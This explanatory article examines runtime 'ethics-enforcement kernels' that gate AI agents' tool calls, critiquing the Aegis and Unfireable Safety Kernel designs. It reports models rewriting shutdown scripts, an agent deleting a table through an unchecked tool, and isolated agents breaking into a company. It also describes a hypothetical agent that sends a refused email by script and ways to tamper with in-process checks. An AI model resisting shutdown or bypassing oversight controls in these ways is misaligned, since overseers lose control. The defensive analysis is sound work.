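# Ethics-enforcement kernels: blocking unauthorised AI actions and proving that they were blocked

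## What an ethics-enforcement kernel is and what it claims

An ethics-enforcement kernel is a component that sits between an AI agent, called the governed agent, and everything that agent can affect. An AI agent here is a language model or other AI system with access to tools such as a mail program, a database or a robot's motors. It acts by issuing tool calls, which are structured requests such as "send this message to this address". The kernel checks each call against a policy, which is a set of machine-readable rules, and either allows or blocks it. It also produces cryptographic evidence of the check, so that people outside the organisation can examine it later.

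The word "ethics" refers to the source of the rules. People decide, for example, that patients' records deserve protection and write a rule to protect them; the kernel applies the rule without doing any moral reasoning. The word "kernel" is also used loosely, since the component need not belong to an operating-system kernel, the privileged core program of a computer. The field has no settled name for these systems. *Cryptographic Runtime Governance for Autonomous AI Systems* (Mazzocchetti, 2026) describes Aegis, a "runtime governance architecture" from SPQR Technologies. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) describes a "safety kernel" from ARYA Labs. Both papers are preprints by people who work for the company behind the system.

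### One email at the gate

Suppose a clinic's front office runs an agent that is allowed to read patient records and send messages. Its one rule is that no patient record may leave the clinic without recorded consent. A receptionist asks the agent to arrange physiotherapy for a patient's bad knee. The agent finds a practice across town, drafts a referral and attaches the patient's record because the physiotherapist will probably find it useful.

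The agent proposes a tool call that names a recipient, a text and an attachment. The call stops at the gate, the point at which the system holds an action until the kernel allows or refuses it, whereas in an ungoverned office the mail program would carry it out at once. The kernel then has to establish whether the address lies outside the clinic, whether the message contains a patient record, and whether the consent register holds a consent from this patient that covers this disclosure.

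If the register holds no such consent, the kernel refuses the call and the email is not sent. The agent receives the refusal and can propose something else, such as the same referral without the attachment or a note asking the patient for permission. If the consent is on file, the kernel allows the call and the mail server sends the message. Either way, the kernel records the proposed action, the policy version, the decision and the time.

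A fail-closed kernel blocks any action whose check it cannot complete, so if a database fault takes the consent register offline, the email has to wait. This protects the record, but it also delays the referral of a patient who has already consented, and in medicine delay can cause harm.

### Deciding, enforcing and the reference monitor

Engineers usually separate the gate's two jobs. A policy decision point decides whether an action is allowed, and a policy enforcement point holds the action until it can apply that decision. In the clinic, the mail gateway could enforce decisions made by a separate program that checks the rule and the consent register. The same program can then serve enforcement points for email, file uploads and printing, so a rule only has to be changed in one place. But the split also means that a message can go out despite a correct refusal, if the mail gateway sends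 it without waiting for the decision.

The underlying idea is more than fifty years old. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out what a panel of specialists thought this would require. The panel worried most about a malicious user who already has legitimate access and can write programs. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be pictured as a matrix, with users and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and privileges such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

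The panel attached three requirements to the mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs escape the check, Anderson reasons, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) equates this with being capable of a proof of correctness.

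Testing the system by attacking it is a poor substitute for that last requirement. "Tiger teams", groups that try to break in on the owner's behalf, can reveal flaws, but Anderson notes that when a team fails to break in, the owner still doesn't know whether the system is secure.

Satisfying all three at once is difficult, as the report's example of Honeywell's HIS 635 computer shows. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the system did not always invoke the check. GCOS III did not qualify as a reference monitor either, because with its supporting software it contained 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

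Anderson used the term "security kernel" for the software part of this machinery. Ethics-enforcement kernels take their name from it and face the same difficulty. Engineers now call mediation complete when every action with an effect passes through the gate, but a kernel that covers more routes and must understand what an attachment contains tends to grow, which makes it harder to verify.

The clinic's rule also can't be fully expressed in the simplest form of access matrix. The agent may read records and may send mail, so the matrix allows both actions. The agent breaches the rule when it reads a record and mails it to a particular recipient without the required consent.

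Dobrin and Chmiel say that AI agents invert the older threat, because security engineers once defended software from malicious users and must now defend the software's surroundings from the software. This seems somewhat overdrawn, since the 1972 panel already wanted to confine running programs. Unlike those programs, an agent chooses its own steps, at high speed. A hostile sentence in an email it reads can redirect those steps, an attack known as prompt injection.

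### Hashes, signatures and three meanings of "witness"

Regulators and patients can inspect the gate's record but cannot watch the gate operate. The record's value to them depends on two standard cryptographic tools.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, its digest. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls its standard hash algorithms secure because nobody can feasibly find a file that matches a given digest, or two different files that share one. Any change to a file will almost certainly change its digest. The clinic can therefore log the digest of the referral email instead of copying the patient's details into the log. It can also log a policy digest, which identifies the exact version of the policy. If an administrator quietly adds an exception for physiotherapists on Tuesday, the entries from Wednesday will carry a different policy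 digest.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer signs with a private key, which must stay secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* explains that the recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, so the signatory cannot easily disown it later.

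A valid signature does not show that the signed statement is true. If a bug leads the kernel to sign "consent found" without consulting the register, the signature will still verify. Signatures may also become less secure over time. NIST warns that quantum computers threaten the current signature standards, and in August 2024 the US Secretary of Commerce approved two new standards designed to resist such attacks. This matters for medical records that a court may want to examine decades from now.

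Specialists use the word "witness" for three different things. One is a cryptographic witness, which is evidence an outsider can use to verify that the kernel made a specific check on a specific action. The signed entry about the referral email is meant to be such a witness, but the bug described above shows that a signature alone may not be enough.

Cryptographers also use "witness" to mean the private data behind a zero-knowledge proof, which proves that a computation gave a stated result without revealing anything else about that data. For example, the clinic might prove to a regulator that a valid consent covered the email without revealing whose consent it was. The consent form would then be the "secret input", a term that avoids confusion with the other meaning of "witness".

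Engineers who build logs also use the word for an independent party that signs the log's state at intervals, so that the log's operator cannot rewrite it unnoticed. A patients' association could do this for the clinic, though "co-signer" describes the role better.

### Training, filters and logs

Most efforts to make AI systems behave well focus on the model itself. Developers train it on human judgments of its answers or against a written set of principles. A well-trained agent would seldom try to send a record without consent, so fewer bad proposals reach the gate, but training cannot stop a bad proposal once the agent has made it. Training also gives outsiders little to check, because nobody can tell from a model's weights that it will never send such an email.

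Dobrin and Chmiel cite tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies the behaviour of AI models. Palisade found that leading reasoning models rewrote or disabled a shutdown script in a meaningful fraction of trials, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Dobrin and Chmiel call training "training-time" alignment and prompting "inference-time" alignment, and they place the kernel in an additional layer, "execution-time" alignment.

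This scheme groups content filters with prompting. A filter inspects text entering or leaving the model, and it usually runs inside the agent's own process, the running program that also handles the agent's tools. Dobrin and Chmiel object to that placement because code in a Python process can replace the filter's module or overwrite the function that performs the check. A control inside the agent's process is therefore "by construction, reachable by that system".

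The argument is strong for an agent that can execute code in that process. It is weaker for a model that only produces text for a separate program to parse, because such a model can't overwrite anything, although it may still phrase a message so that the filter misses it. The benefit of separation therefore depends on which tools the agent has. A kernel also does not replace the filter, since Dobrin and Chmiel's system mediates actions and leaves text filtering to the application.

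A log differs more simply, because someone reads it too late to stop the action. An auditor who finds the referral email on Friday can report it, discipline someone and improve the rule, but the physiotherapist has had the record since Tuesday.

In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) distinguish a monitor, which observes a running system, from an enforcer, which also modifies the system's behaviour so that it complies with a specification. Their enforcer governs a care robot for diabetic patients in rehabilitation, under nine rules with exceptions. One rule requires the robot to suspend a training session and alert a nurse if the exercises cause physical problems. A gate that can only allow or refuse actions could stop the next exercise, but it could not call the nurse. Their notion of enforcement is therefore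 wider than what the clinic's kernel needs.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a gate came from the reference monitor, and the idea that a gate could require proof came from operating-systems work in the 1990s. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed proof-carrying code as a way for an operating-system kernel to run code from strangers safely and at full speed. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and the code's supplier must attach a formal proof that the code obeys it. The kernel checks the proof once and then runs the code without further checks.

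In Necula and Lee's experiment with network packet filters, loading the code and checking its proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds. Tampering with the code either invalidates the proof or leaves code that still satisfies the policy, which is harmless by the policy's standard. The kernel needs no cryptography or trusted third party. The supplier of the code has to produce the proof, however, and Necula and Lee counted automating this among the most serious obstacles to practical use. Their experiments also dealt with the memory addresses that a program may read or write, which can be defined much more exactly than a term like "patient record".

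The first enforcement components with ethical rules were designed for military robots. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) designed and demonstrated a prototype component that restricts a robot's lethal action to what the laws of war and the rules of engagement permit. The governor sits between the robot's control software and its actuators and blocks impermissible attacks. Each prohibition is a logical formula. One forbids an attack when the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark.

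Arkin's governor closely resembles the clinic's kernel and has a similar weak point. Arkin and colleagues assume that the robot can discriminate between targets with a known degree of uncertainty, which is arguably the harder problem. Without that assumption, the formulas have no reliable inputs. Arkin considered the approach general, and told Robohub, a robotics news site, that his group had developed an "intervening" version of the governor for health care.

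Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) combine these ideas on a far larger scale in *Provably safe systems*. They propose "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks that an action complies with a formal specification before the action takes place. A DNA synthesiser, drone or data centre would not operate without a proof of safety. Like proof-carrying code, the proposal relies on proofs being easy to check even when finding them takes enormous ingenuity. A person can therefore accept a proof from an AI system that they have no reason to trust.

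Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence. But their paper is a self-described manifesto with a list of open problems, and it reports no working system of this kind. Proving that a system meets a formal specification also requires somebody to write that specification first. They acknowledge that requirements such as not driving humanity extinct are complex to specify, and suggest starting with easier ones, such as guaranteeing that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

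### The claim as an argument

The central claim for these systems is that they block every action that breaks the rules, and that outsiders can verify this. In its strongest form, Mazzocchetti writes that the proof an Aegis system produces shows "it could not have acted unethically even if it wanted to". Elsewhere Mazzocchetti is much more modest, limiting the paper to the feasibility of enforcement in a controlled setting and setting aside the "upstream problem of moral or legal policy specification".

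Premise 1: Every effect passes the gate.

Premise 2: The gate can tell whether an action breaks the written rule.

Premise 3: The written rule captures the norm that people wanted to uphold.

Premise 4: The evidence shows the real check on the real action, and omits nothing.

Premise 5: The kernel, its keys and its rules are intact and working.

Conclusion: No action that breaks the rules takes effect, and outsiders can verify this.

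If every effect passes the gate and the kernel is working, the kernel must have allowed any email that left the clinic. If the gate can also tell violations from permitted actions, the email complied with the written rule. If that rule captures the norm, the email did not betray the patient's confidence. Complete and genuine evidence then allows an outsider to confirm all this without taking the clinic's word for it. Someone who takes "the rules" to mean only the text of the policy can drop Premise 3, but can then no longer call the result ethical.

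Each premise can fail while the others hold. The agent might save the patient's record to a shared online folder that has no gate, in which case the email log would be accurate but irrelevant. It might describe the patient's condition in ordinary prose in the message, and the kernel might not recognise the description as part of a record. Violations of some rules can't be seen at any single moment, which raises a separate question about what a gate can enforce.

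Even when the kernel works as designed, its rule may defeat its own purpose by allowing or blocking the wrong releases. A frightened patient may sign a consent form without understanding it, and the kernel will then release the patient's record. It will also refuse a request from doctors treating an unconscious patient at another hospital if no consent has been recorded.

If something replaces an attachment after the kernel checks it but before the mail server sends it, the signed log entry would be genuine but would describe an email that nobody received. The clinic might also remove embarrassing entries from the log before giving it to an auditor.

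Dobrin and Chmiel list four properties that a control needs: a separate process, a position on the only path to the action, fail-closed behaviour, and signed evidence that outsiders can verify. They consider each necessary but none sufficient alone. The four properties concern where the control sits, what happens when it fails and what evidence it leaves, so a kernel with all of them could still apply a badly written rule or misjudge what an attachment contains.

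The remaining requirement is that the kernel, its keys and its rules are intact. Security engineers use the term "trusted base" for the hardware, code, keys and people that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. It is usually larger than the kernel. Anderson's reference monitor depended on correct identification of users, physical protection of the machines, protected communications and working hardware. The clinic's trusted base also includes the staff who enter consents into the register, since a false entry will pass every later check.

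It must also include whoever holds the signing keys. Dobrin and Chmiel concede that their architecture does not stop an operator who signs a malicious policy. They argue that others who hold the public key can detect the misuse, but that preventing it would require several parties to approve a change together. They have not yet built that mechanism.

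## The Aegis design and its trial

Aegis is a good first case because Mazzocchetti claims to have built every part of it, from sealing the rules to producing a proof that an outsider can check. Mazzocchetti described the system in several papers in 2025 and added a comparison with an ungoverned agent in the March 2026 preprint. Mazzocchetti calls the governed agent Civitas and the components that govern it Aegis.

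### Sealing the rules at first boot

The rules make up the Immutable Ethics Policy Layer (IEPL). People write these rules, which set out the agent's operating limits, its prohibited actions and the procedure for amending the IEPL. At the clinic, the IEPL would include the consent rule.

Mazzocchetti's *Lex Incipit*, the earliest of the 2025 papers, describes how the policy is loaded. One program computes a digest of the approved text and signs it. A gateway checks the signed digest, logs a receipt and passes the policy to the components that enforce it.

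When the system first starts, it performs the Genesis Lock, which ties together the hardware's identity, the sealed policy and the signature of the founding authority, whom Mazzocchetti calls the Auctor. If someone at the clinic deleted the consent rule and tried to start the agent, the policy digest would no longer match the sealed one, and the system should refuse to run. The evidence archive for *Lex Veritas*, another of the 2025 papers, includes a video of a system locking itself at first boot because it has no verified policy.

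"Immutable" is too strong, since a quorum of validators can amend the policy and renew the lock. The tie to the hardware also looks unfinished, because Mazzocchetti still listed hardware-rooted attestation as future work in 2026. Attestation is a signed statement, usually from a chip, about which program a machine is running. Without it, a regulator has to trust the clinic's claim that genuine Aegis software is running in front of the mail server.

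### The publish loop

Suppose the clinic's agent has drafted its referral and attached the patient's record. Mazzocchetti's term for letting an output leave the system is publishing, and it involves four components:

1. The Ethics Verification Agent (EVA) compares the proposed email with the IEPL.
2. The system generates a Proof of Conduct. This is a zero-knowledge proof, and Mazzocchetti describes it as showing that the behaviour was lawful under the policy without exposing the model's internals.
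3. The Enforcement Kernel Module (EKM) holds the email at the publish gate and commits it only if the checks succeed.
4. The Immutable Logging Kernel (ILK) records the result in a log whose entries are linked by hashes.

The loop also tests uncertainty against a threshold, α, whose value Mazzocchetti never gives. For example, an email with no attachment might mention in passing that the patient hurt the knee falling down drunk, and it is debatable whether that discloses part of a medical record. A strict threshold would stop many such emails, while a loose one would let most of them through. *Lex Fiducia*, also from 2025, lists "operational thresholds" among the things that validators may change after the Genesis Lock. If α is one of these, the sealed policy does not determine how cautious the gate is.

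Mazzocchetti's algorithm commits an action if it passes every check and otherwise locks the system down. At the clinic, one doubtful email would therefore also stop the agent from sending appointment reminders. In a lockdown the EKM issues a Shutdown Certificate, a signed record that seals the logs and the digests of the model's state, identifies the breach and goes out to the validators. No administrator can appeal against it. In *Lex Digitalis*, Mazzocchetti proposes that regulators recognise such certificates as a new class of legal instrument, a kind of self-executing injunction.

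EVA's job expands between the papers, which bears on Premise 2, that the gate can tell whether an action breaks the written rule. In *Lex Incipit*, EVA monitors the filesystem for changes to the policy files, and the EKM blocks unauthorised changes to the policy or the model's weights. In the later *Lex Fiducia*, EVA also evaluates every output the agent proposes.

EVA only has to compare two digests to find out whether somebody has altered a policy file, and the comparison is exact, but it has to interpret an email to find out whether the email discloses a patient's record. A system could therefore be excellent at detecting altered files and poor at detecting disclosures.

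### Tampering with the policy

The first of the 2026 preprint's two experiments tested the easier task. In 100 trials, the tester changed the policy's hash while the system was running. EVA detected the mismatch, proof verification failed, and the EKM issued a signed Shutdown Certificate. Verification took a median of 238 milliseconds, with a spread of 17 milliseconds.

This is some evidence for Premise 5, which requires the kernel, its keys and its rules to be intact. It suggests that a crude change to the policy makes SPQR's own test system halt rather than keep running silently under the new rules. Mazzocchetti's earlier *Lex Incipit* reports that the system detected every unauthorised change and accepted none, but does not give the number of changes attempted.

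Mazzocchetti measures the 238-millisecond verification latency from a proof challenge or an integrity mismatch to the verification outcome. The figure therefore does not necessarily include the time EVA takes to notice the change or the time the EKM then takes to stop the agent. If EVA inspected the files once a minute, for example, the agent could send many emails under the altered policy and the verification latency would still be 238 milliseconds.

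The attack was also narrow. Mazzocchetti's threat model gives the adversary access to memory, files, and input and output. An adversary with that much access does not need to change the policy hash, the one thing EVA certainly checks. They could try to alter EVA so that it always reports a match, or steal the key that signs the certificates, and the tamper test covers neither attack.

### Governed against ungoverned

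The second experiment compares Civitas under Aegis with an ungoverned agent on matched tasks. Each task offers actions that comply with the policy and actions that do not, and some imitate the conditions of tampering. Mazzocchetti ran 10,000 "decision epochs" per trial and reports averages over five runs, with their standard deviations:

| Measure | Governed agent | Ungoverned agent |
|---|---|---|
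| Episodes in which published behaviour stayed within policy | 98.2% ± 0.7 | 65.7% ± 3.1 |
| Episodes in which controls blocked publication | 12.3% ± 1.4 | 0.0% ± 0.0 |
| Episodes needed to recover after a disturbance | 2.3 ± 0.6 | 7.1 ± 1.2 |
| Added time to publish (median) | 9.4 ms | baseline |

The governed system's compliance is 32.5 percentage points higher, and the results barely vary between runs, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Something about the governed system made it behave better on these tasks, but it is still unclear what.

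Of the governed episodes, 1.8% were not within policy. Mazzocchetti's metric counts published behaviour, so these are not attempts that the gate stopped. If an epoch is the same as an episode, there were about 180 of them in every trial of 10,000 epochs. Yet the same preprint describes the Proof of Conduct as showing that the system could not have acted unethically, and Mazzocchetti likewise claims in *Lex Fiducia* that Aegis ensures agents cannot behave unethically. A rate of 98.2% would be respectable for a filter, but one counterexample is enough to refute a claim of impossibility.

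The scorers may have used a broader standard than the IEPL, and the 180 or so episodes may have followed the policy's wording but violated its intention. In that case, the claim about enforcement would hold, but Premise 3, that the written rule captures the norm, would fail. Otherwise, EVA passed actions that broke the written rules, and Premise 2 failed. In either case, the scorers could recognise violations that the gate had let through. The description of the methods does not specify who or what did the scoring.

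The text's history explains some of the mismatch. The sentence about being unable to act unethically appears almost word for word in the earlier *Lex Fiducia*, which reports internal tests of shutdowns, validator votes and logging but no comparison with an ungoverned agent. Mazzocchetti seems to have carried the older, bolder passages into the 2026 preprint and added a more careful evaluation. The later wording, that violations become non-executable "within a controlled runtime governance framework", is closer to what the trial could support, although the 1.8% figure counts against that claim too.

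### Where the improvement came from

The ungoverned agent had no guardrail of any kind, so its veto rate was 0.0%. A few lines of ordinary code that refused to email any file from the patients' folder would have blocked some actions without zero-knowledge proofs, a hash-linked log or the Genesis Lock. Mazzocchetti did not test a plain rule checker like this, so the trial cannot show that cryptography contributed anything to the 32.5 points.

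No prompt guardrail or simple text filter blocked anything in the preprint's reported results, and the conclusion lists a comparison with non-cryptographic guardrails as future work. Yet Mazzocchetti writes in one passage that prompt guardrails and simple text filters serve as the "non cryptographic baseline".

The cryptography is meant to let outsiders confirm what the gate did, which a plain rule checker does not allow, rather than to improve the agent's behaviour. This is a good defence of the design, but it means the compliance figures are not evidence for the cryptographic part. That part needs a separate test, such as whether outside auditors can catch an operator who falsifies the record.

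Blocking explains at most 12.3 points of the improvement shown in the table, which leaves about 20 points unexplained. The ungoverned agent broke the rules in 34.3% of episodes, and the governed agent did so in 1.8%. Aegis blocked publication in 12.3% of episodes. Even if every block stopped a genuine violation, the governed agent tried to break the rules in only about 14% of episodes.

The governed agent seems simply to have proposed fewer violations, possibly because it was a different agent from the baseline. Mazzocchetti describes the baseline as "stateless", meaning it keeps no memory from one decision to the next, while *Lex Fiducia* presents Civitas as a system that learns from its own outputs. An agent with a memory can learn from a refusal and stop proposing the same forbidden action, which would be a benefit of having a gate. The governed agent could also be a better agent. Mazzocchetti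 may also have counted deferred actions separately from vetoes, in which case the gate intervened more often than the table shows.

A more informative experiment would run the same agent with no gate, with a plain rule checker, and with Aegis. Comparing the first two would measure the value of blocking, and the third would show what Aegis adds and its drawbacks.

The trial results also omit how many of the blocked actions were harmless. A gate that blocked one email in eight at random would have the same veto rate as one that blocked only violations. At the clinic, blocking harmless emails would delay patients' referrals without protecting them.

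### A lockdown that did not last

The trial is hard to reconcile with the publish loop, in which any failed check locks the system down. As the trial is described, the governed system could also defer or veto an action, and it evidently kept running afterwards. With 12.3% of episodes blocked, a system that shut down at its first block would run for about eight episodes on average, but Civitas ran for thousands.

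The governed agent needed an average of 2.3 episodes to return to stable operation after a disturbance. Under *Lex Veritas* (Mazzocchetti, 2025), a system in shutdown needs resealing before it can start again, and *Lex Fiducia* requires the validators to reinstate it. Unless somebody repeatedly resealed the system during the trial, most disturbances cannot have caused the kind of shutdown these papers describe.

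Presumably the software that Mazzocchetti tested locks down only when the policy is damaged, and vetoes a forbidden action without locking down. That would be sensible, and the clinic would much prefer it, but it is not the published algorithm. The trial's figures therefore come from a system whose decision procedure outsiders have not seen.

### Two latencies that do not fit together

Mazzocchetti reports that generating and verifying a proof adds 9.4 milliseconds to publication, but also that verification alone takes 238 milliseconds, about 25 times as long. The preprint does not reconcile the two figures.

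Both numbers could be right if, for example, Aegis makes only a quick check on each ordinary action and saves the full proof for when something has changed. *Lex Veritas* suggests this, since it describes full revalidation as triggered by a change to the files. *Lex Incipit* gives a verification overhead below 20 milliseconds, and Mazzocchetti still listed full integration of the proofs as future work at that point, so a figure of this size is achievable without them. But most actions would then proceed without a complete proof of their own, whereas *Lex Fiducia* promises a proof for every execution cycle.

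Alternatively, the system might release the action first and finish verifying it in the background. This would be fast, but if the proof for an email failed, the email would already have been sent and the gate could only record the failure. The system might also verify actions in batches to spread the verification time across them, which raises the same question of whether earlier actions wait for later ones.

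The choice of figure affects comparisons with other systems. In *KYA*, Quadri (2026) describes a rival governance layer of the same name from Veldt Labs and cites 238 milliseconds for Aegis. KYA records a change in an agent's trust score in a median of 1.2 to 12.1 milliseconds, depending on the database, and Quadri concludes that this is one to two orders of magnitude faster. Compared with Aegis's 9.4-millisecond figure, that advantage would largely disappear. With either figure, the operations are different, because KYA does not attach a zero-knowledge proof to each record.

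### What a Proof of Conduct proves

Mazzocchetti writes in *Lex Veritas* that the EKM "proves enforcement through cryptographic witnesses". A zero-knowledge proof always establishes some exact mathematical statement, and its value to an outsider depends entirely on what the statement is. "The behaviour was lawful under the policy" is a description in English. Mazzocchetti does not give the exact proposition behind it, and at least three candidates would fit:

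- The policy file in use has the same digest as the one sealed at the Genesis Lock.
- EVA's program ran on this particular email, under this policy, and returned "pass".
- The email did not disclose a patient's record without consent.

A patient wants the third of these. A proof about a computation can supply it only if the computation recognises records correctly and the consent register is accurate. Premise 4 requires the second, which would be a true cryptographic witness. A proof of the first would be useful, but it would remain valid even if EVA never looked at the email.

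The few details Mazzocchetti has published point toward the first. The log samples in *Lex Veritas* record the creation of proofs for three files (the policy, a manifest and a certificate from the system's first start), not for actions by the agent.

The 2026 preprint shows one log entry for an action, "redact_personal_data", which EVA passed and the EKM committed. The entry gives the time as 03:00:51 on 9 June 2025, along with a site number and a policy digest. *Lex Veritas* gives the same time, site number and digest for the system's "first ignition". The entry also contains a value labelled as its STARK proof (STARKs are the family of zero-knowledge proofs that Aegis uses). The value is shortened, but as far as it can be compared, it matches the digest that *Lex Veritas* gives for a file called latest_verification.yaml.

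There may be an innocent explanation, such as the logger stamping every entry with data from the first start, or Mazzocchetti assembling the entry as an illustration. A digest can also identify a proof stored elsewhere. But nobody can verify a proof from its digest alone, and a file that dates from the system's ignition is an unlikely place for evidence about a later redaction. Readers can see from the entry what an Aegis record looks like, but they can't use it to check that the redaction complied with anything.

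### Stated limits and the lack of replication

Mazzocchetti concedes much of this in the 2026 preprint, writing that broader independent replication would materially strengthen its empirical claims. He also acknowledges that the trial did not cover adversarial prompting, poor networks, failing validators or transfer to other fields. Adversarial prompting is the most serious gap for an agent like the clinic's, which reads email from strangers.

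Other limits concern the people around the system. Validators could collude, or an institution could capture them. Encoding contested norms may introduce biases. Human judgment is still needed to write the first policy, set the rules for amending it and decide what counts as adequate evidence. In *Lex Fiducia*, by contrast, Mazzocchetti wrote that Aegis "renders oversight unnecessary".

Mazzocchetti also declares a conflict of interest, having founded SPQR Technologies and owning the intellectual property in Aegis. The 2025 papers mention nine pending US patent applications. The work had no external funding. Mazzocchetti designed both the system and its trial, chose the baseline and stands to gain from the outcome. This doesn't make the results wrong, but independent checking would ordinarily make up for it.

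Outsiders can't verify Aegis at present because its source code is closed. This is particularly awkward because its main selling point is that nobody should have to trust its operator. In 2025 Mazzocchetti cited national security and proprietary licensing as reasons for the secrecy, and offered reviewers confidential access to documents under a non-disclosure agreement. The 2026 preprint gives only the proprietary reason and offers further summaries to editors and reviewers on request. Demonstration videos show a system shutting down after tampering, but they are little evidence of how often shutdowns fail.

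No independent replication of the trial appears to have been published. Quadri repeats the 238-millisecond figure without having run Aegis. *The Aegis Protocol* (2025) describes a different system with a similar name, which uses another family of proofs, Halo2, to show that an agent's action complies with a policy. According to *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026), the evaluation of that system was a simulation that drew its proof times from a statistical distribution instead of measuring them. Its results therefore cannot confirm Mazzocchetti's figures. Nobody else can confirm them until SPQR releases the Aegis software or lets an outside laboratory run it.

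## Making the gate the only path to an effect

Premise 1 is that every effect passes the gate, which engineers call complete mediation. It depends on every program, account and network connection through which the agent could act, so inspecting the kernel alone cannot establish it. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) define an "execution boundary" as the last point at which a system can still deny an action before it affects the outside world. They add that whether every route to the effect crosses that point depends on the deployment. They work for a security company, and they state that their specification does not establish complete mediation.

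In many products, the agent's software requests permission and then acts on the answer, so the check works only as long as the software makes the request. The alternative is to make the action fail without the kernel's approval. For example, a mail server might reject every message that doesn't come from the kernel's gateway, so if an agent skipped the check, its email would not be delivered.

### A second way to send mail

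Suppose a technician at the clinic gave the agent the password to the front-desk mailbox so it could read incoming requests. The password also works for sending. The kernel governs the agent's "send message" tool, but the agent can also run short scripts, which the clinic allows because they are useful for tidying appointment lists.

The kernel refuses the physiotherapy referral because the register has no record of consent. The agent still has to arrange the referral, so it writes a script that logs in to the mail server and sends the same email and attachment. It may do this without malice if it treats the refusal as a fault in the tool.

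The rule was right and the kernel applied it correctly, but the record still left the clinic. The log was also accurate, and an auditor who read it would conclude that the kernel had protected the patient.

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* illustrates the problem of leftover credentials with an agent that receives an email token for one task and keeps it during the next, which doesn't involve email. Anyone who compromises the agent during the second task gains access to the mail. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a free software package for checking agents' actions, neither tracks such credentials nor revokes them between tasks.

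An agent can also get around a check by using a different tool. Sheth's *Announcing Agent Control* describes how an agent at a large company deleted a database table. The company's engineers had written a check for the deletion command, but the agent reached the database through another tool call. This is only an anecdote, since Sheth doesn't name the company and is the chief technology officer of Galileo, which sells monitoring software for agents.

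### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

Dobrin and Chmiel designed their kernel around this problem. Each of the four properties they require closes off a particular way around a control:

- The control runs in a separate process. The agent can read its interface but cannot write to its code, configuration or stored state.
- The control checks each action beforehand and sits on the only path to it, so the agent cannot decline to ask.
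- The control is fail-closed at two levels. It denies a single request if the kernel is unreachable or returns an answer with a bad signature. If the kernel is missing or misconfigured at start-up, the agent itself does not start.
- Every allowed action leaves an entry in a log that outsiders can check, signed with a key that the control does not hold. This is meant to expose a control that an attacker has taken over and that now approves everything.

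Dobrin and Chmiel don't claim that any of these is new. They think the second distinguishes their design from controls inside the agent's runtime.

A request must get through four gates, and any of them can refuse it:

| Gate | Position | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Web-server check | In front of the services | Requests that bypass the application, for example through an exposed debugging port |
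| Application middleware | Before each protected request handler | Ordinary requests; this is the main enforcement point |
| Dispatch hook | Where the software calls each tool | A handler that somebody has configured wrongly |
| Circuit breaker | In the library that contacts the kernel | Kernel outages, during which it refuses requests locally |

An automated checklist rejects any build that lacks one of the gates. While the system runs, a background program looks for allowed actions that did not pass through the expected gates.

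Dobrin and Chmiel call their start-up rule "no kernel, no agent". The agent does not start unless it can reach the kernel, and it stops taking consequential actions if the kernel is unreachable for longer than a set tolerance.

The kernel's list of enforcement routes is fixed when engineers compile the program, so an agent can't ask it to accept a new tool. Some policy settings, such as which software modules a worker may load, have to change while the system runs. A separate program handles those changes, with limits on who may make them. In that program, an empty list of patterns means "allow everything for this path". This is an odd default for a fail-closed design, although Dobrin and Chmiel treat setting it as a privileged operation.

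The kernel signs each log entry with its own key. The operator also signs the chain of entries, using a key that they generate and keep elsewhere, for instance on a hardware token. Someone who takes over the kernel therefore cannot produce a log that verifies under the operator's public key. Outsiders with the policy and the requests can also recompute what each decision should have been. These measures cover only requests that reach the kernel, so they don't help with an email sent by another route.

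Besides text filtering and misuse of the operator key, the stated exclusions include prompt injection, which the kernel does not prevent. An agent might also learn something from the pattern of refusals, such as which patients have signed a consent form, and Dobrin and Chmiel have not yet implemented the known countermeasures. An attacker can stop the clinic's referrals by flooding the kernel with requests, because the kernel then refuses everything.

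The most important limit is that Dobrin and Chmiel's threat model assumes the operator's infrastructure is trustworthy, including the host machine and the network gates between the agent and its actions. By their own account, an agent can't go around the kernel only if whoever installs the system has closed off every alternative route. This restates Premise 1, which the clinic's own technicians would have to make true.

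The four gates would not necessarily stop the clinic's script. The circuit breaker is part of a library inside the program that uses it, and the dispatch hook runs where that program calls a tool. An agent that can run code in that program could presumably tamper with both, which is Dobrin and Chmiel's own objection to in-process filters. The web-server check is harder to reach, but it covers only traffic to the services behind it, and the script connects directly to the mail server. The background program looks for *allowed* actions that skipped a gate, but the script never requested permission. In Dobrin and Chmiel's main containment test, every attempt went through the kernel, so the test doesn't show whether an agent could bypass it.

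Operators can be wrong about whether an agent is isolated. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July during a cyber evaluation.

### Checks that the agent's own software calls

Dobrin and Chmiel compare their kernel with Galileo's Agent Control, Microsoft's toolkit and a Microsoft design called the Authorization Fabric. They object that in all three, the agent decides whether to invoke the control. The makers' documentation mostly supports this, with important qualifications.

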